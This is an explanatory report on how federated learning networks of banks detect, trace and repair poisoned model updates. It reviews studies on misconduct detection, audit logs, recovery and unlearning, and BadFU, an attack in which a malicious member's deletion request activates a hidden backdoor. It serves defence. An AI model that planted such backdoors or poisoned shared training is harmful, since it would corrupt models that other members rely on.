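Kuo and Pham (2022), in *Detecting model misconducts in decentralized healthcare federated learning*, studied a network without a central server, where every site could see the others' models. They simulated four sites with three sets of medical records: 1,253 patients with possible heart attacks, 141 patients tested for cancer and 157,493 patients at risk of a bowel infection. Each site had a random quarter of the records, and the sites trained a simple statistical model together.

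The researchers defined ten types of misconduct, based on academic misconduct. A site might plagiarise by resubmitting an old model, fabricate one from zeros or random numbers, or falsify its real result, for example by reversing it or adding noise. In the simulation, each model a site sent had a one in four chance of being false.

Each site ran three checks on the models it received: one for copies and empty models, one for sudden changes of direction, and one for unusual performance on the site's own patients. Failing any check counted as misconduct. The checks took about a millisecond per round.

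The detector caught between 87% and 100% of the misconduct. Its precision, the share of accusations that were correct, depended on how specific the accusation had to be. The last column below shows the precision of a detector that accused everyone every time, calculated from the one-in-four chance. For the last two rows, the calculation assumes that the published totals of rounds cover all 30 repetitions, which gives about eight rounds per run with the smaller datasets and 30 with the largest.

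| What the detector had to identify | Precision in the study | Precision from accusing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The site and the round | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The round only | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.68 |
| The site only, smaller datasets | 0.74 to 0.90 | About 0.90 |
| The site only, largest dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kuo and Pham regard the high detection rate as the main result, because missing misconduct is harmful. But accusing everyone would have caught all the misconduct with similar precision, so the detector seems to have added little. Misconduct was also far more common in the study than it would be among ten banks. If only one model in 1,000 were false, a detector that accused nearly everyone would be wrong almost every time, and no bank could act on its accusations.

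The study did not include backdoors, and Kuo and Pham acknowledge that they did not test complex models or sites with different kinds of patients. Having members test one another's models on their own data still seems worthwhile, but the banks would need much better evidence before suspending anyone.

### Tracing a missed fraud to its source

Suppose the banks discover a fraud that the model should have caught. If the coordinator has kept every update, it can estimate how much each bank contributed to the error. With equal weights, a simple score for bank $k$ is

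$$s_k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\nabla\ell(w_t)\cdot\Delta_{k,t}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on the missed payment and $\nabla\ell(w_t)$ shows how that error responds to a small change in each parameter in round $t$. A positive score means that the bank's updates made the error worse. For example, suppose there is one parameter, and raising it by 1 would lower the error by 2. In each of 50 rounds, nine banks send +0.1 and the tenth sends −1. Each honest bank scores −1, while the tenth scores +10.

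A high score shows which updates did the damage, but not who was responsible or whether they meant to do it. To find that out, investigators need the bank's own records of who changed its labels, who logged in and which software it ran.

If all ten banks have high scores, the cause is more likely to be shared software or bought data. If none do, investigators should check the starting model and the server. They can repeat the aggregation from the stored updates, and if the result differs from the model the coordinator sent out, someone changed the model on the server.

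Mohammed and colleagues argue that any response to poisoning requires independently verifiable evidence of who acted, what changed and when. Others cannot independently verify a log that only the coordinator holds. To address this, the coordinator could include the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry and send the latest fingerprint to all ten banks. The banks could then tell if the coordinator rewrote an old entry.

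Researchers have recently tried to trace members in harder conditions:

- *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for finding a malicious member after an error typically need information stored during training. A network that deleted its updates could not use them.
- *FedAttr* (2026) estimates individual members' contributions despite secure aggregation and combines the evidence from several rounds. Its purpose is to find out who trained a language model on specially marked documents, and it does not address deliberate poisoning.
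- *ProToken* (2026) traces text from a shared language model to the members whose training shaped it. Its average accuracy was 98.62% across 16 set-ups, and 92% to 95% in larger ones. A fraud model produces a score instead of text, so the method would need adapting.
- *VeilFL* (2026) lets members take part anonymously. If the system rejects a member's submission or finds a duplicate, it can count these faults without identifying the member. A second committee takes the next step in tracing the member only after a set number of faults.

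*VeilFL* protects honest members well, but it leaves accepted submissions out of the fault history. A poisoned update that passed the checks, which is the kind a careful attacker would send, would therefore never count against its sender.

### The tracing log is also a target

An update can reveal the training records used to compute it, so if a network keeps every update for a year, a thief or a curious operator could analyse all of them for those records. Secure aggregation would prevent this, but it would also hide the individual updates used to calculate the tracing score.

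Updates to a small model take little storage. Ten banks training a model with a million four-byte parameters would produce 2 gigabytes of updates in 50 rounds. With a billion parameters, they would produce 2 terabytes. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes keeping only a small part of the update history. This would save space and expose less information, but investigators might need a round that was not kept.

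One middle option is for each bank to store its own updates and give the coordinator only their fingerprints. After an incident, the bank hands over the updates, and the fingerprints show whether it has changed them. A guilty bank could claim to have lost them, so the contract would have to treat missing updates as a breach.

Alternatively, the coordinator could store encrypted updates and split the key so that, for example, any six banks can open them together. No single insider could then read the log, and one guilty bank could not block an investigation. But a tampered program at six banks could also defeat this arrangement if it had access to their parts of the key.

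Either arrangement could work alongside secure aggregation, but a dishonest bank might then log one update and send another. Investigators could open all ten logged updates from a round and compare their sum with the total that the server received. A mismatch would show that someone had lied but would not identify who. The banks would also have to decide in advance what justifies opening the log, because every investigation exposes the honest banks' updates.

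### Going back, starting again or unlearning

Once the banks know the source, they have to repair the model. The quickest way is to return to a version from before the attack. If the tenth bank replaced the model in round 40, the network can go back to round 39 and continue without that bank. But Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the server does not know in which round the attack happened. If the false labels were there from the first round, no clean version exists.

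The safest general method is to retrain from the beginning without the malicious member. Every remaining bank must then repeat all the training rounds, and the model loses everything it learned from the excluded bank. If that bank was a victim, for instance of one dishonest labeller, it could correct the labels and join the retraining.

Federated unlearning tries to remove a member's influence more cheaply. In FedRecover, the server starts a new model without the malicious members but estimates most of the other members' updates instead of asking for them. If a member's gradient was $\bar g$ when the old model was at $\bar w$, the server estimates its gradient at the new model $\hat w$ as

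$$\hat g=\bar g+H(\hat w-\bar w)$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the model changes. Suppose a bank's data favour a parameter of 3 and its gradient is $w-3$, so that $H$ is 1. The old model was at 1 and the stored gradient was −2. If the new model is at 2, the estimate is −2 + 1 = −1, which is correct. For a large model the server can only approximate $H$, so errors build up. It therefore asks for real updates in the first and last few rounds, at intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

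Suppose training takes 500 rounds, and the members compute real updates in the first 20, the last five and every twentieth round in between. They then work in 48 rounds instead of 500, plus any in which an estimate looks abnormal. In one test, Cao and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits among 100 members, 40 of them malicious, and used the trimmed mean. Before recovery, the backdoor worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, with the same 7% error on ordinary images, but FedRecover saved the members 88% of the work on average.

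Other methods make different compromises.

| Method | What the network must have kept | Work for the remaining members | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | A version from before the attack | Repeating the later rounds | The attack may have started earlier than anyone thinks |
| Full retraining | A clean starting model and clean software | Every round again | Highest cost |
| FedRecover | All the models and individual updates | About 12% of full retraining in one test | The log can expose private data |
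| FedEraser | Updates saved at intervals | Adjusting their old updates | Only approximates retraining |
| SIFU | A record of each member's influence | A few further rounds | Adds noise to the model |

*Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) argues that FedEraser is unfair because it spreads the work over every member, including those that did nothing wrong. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of limited corrections followed by brief training. It reports that recent systems using this approach needed much less communication and came close to the accuracy of full retraining.

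Comparisons of unlearning methods can understate the computation required if they leave out the original training, because some methods add computation to ordinary training so that later removal needs less. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026), which tests the removal of one label-flipping member, counts both. Suppose a method adds 10% to the computation for every training run and saves 88% of a full retraining after an attack. It reduces total computation only if more than about 11% of runs need repair.

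For ten banks with a small fraud model, full retraining is probably the better choice. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover mainly for phones and other devices with little computing power, whereas banks have servers. Approximate unlearning becomes more attractive for a large language model, because full retraining could be very expensive.

None of these methods is enough if the poison did not come from a member. A backdoor in the starting model would survive retraining from that model, so the banks would have to start from a different one. If a tampered library reached all ten banks, they would have to install clean software before retraining, or the library would poison the new model too. Meanwhile, they would need another way to block fraud, such as the separate models they used before.

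### A deletion request that activates a backdoor

Networks also need unlearning for ordinary reasons, such as a customer's request to delete data. In August 2025, Lu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit unlearning. In their attack, BadFU, one malicious member among five asks the network to forget some of that member's data. The data had kept a backdoor hidden, and removing their influence activates it.

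The malicious member's backdoor examples made up less than 2% of all the training data. The table shows how often the backdoor worked before and after the network carried out the request.

| How the network removed the data | Images | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | CIFAR-10 photographs | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| FedEraser | CIFAR-10 photographs | 21.6% | 90.8% |
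| SIFU | CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.7% | 85.6% |
| FedU, which subtracts the data's estimated influence | MNIST digits | 24.1% | 60.1% |

Full retraining made the backdoor most effective because it removes the chosen data most completely. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than two percentage points in all four cases. When an honest member asked for a deletion instead, the backdoor did not become active.

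Robust aggregation did not prevent the attack either. With the median, the backdoor worked on 6.6% of photographs before the request and 96.3% afterwards. With the trimmed mean, its success rate rose from 7.2% to 77.0%. The experiments used only images. On a harder collection with 100 classes, the backdoor was less well hidden before the request.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the server compare the data in a deletion request with ordinary training data and reject suspicious requests. In a federated network the server cannot see those data, so an auditor would have to examine them at the bank. The banks may also be unable to refuse a request, because the law can give customers a right to deletion. But they can treat the model produced by the deletion as new and test it before any bank uses it. If the audit or the tests reveal something suspicious, it is safer to retrain without any data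 from the bank that made the request, because the examples that created the backdoor are among those it did not ask to delete.
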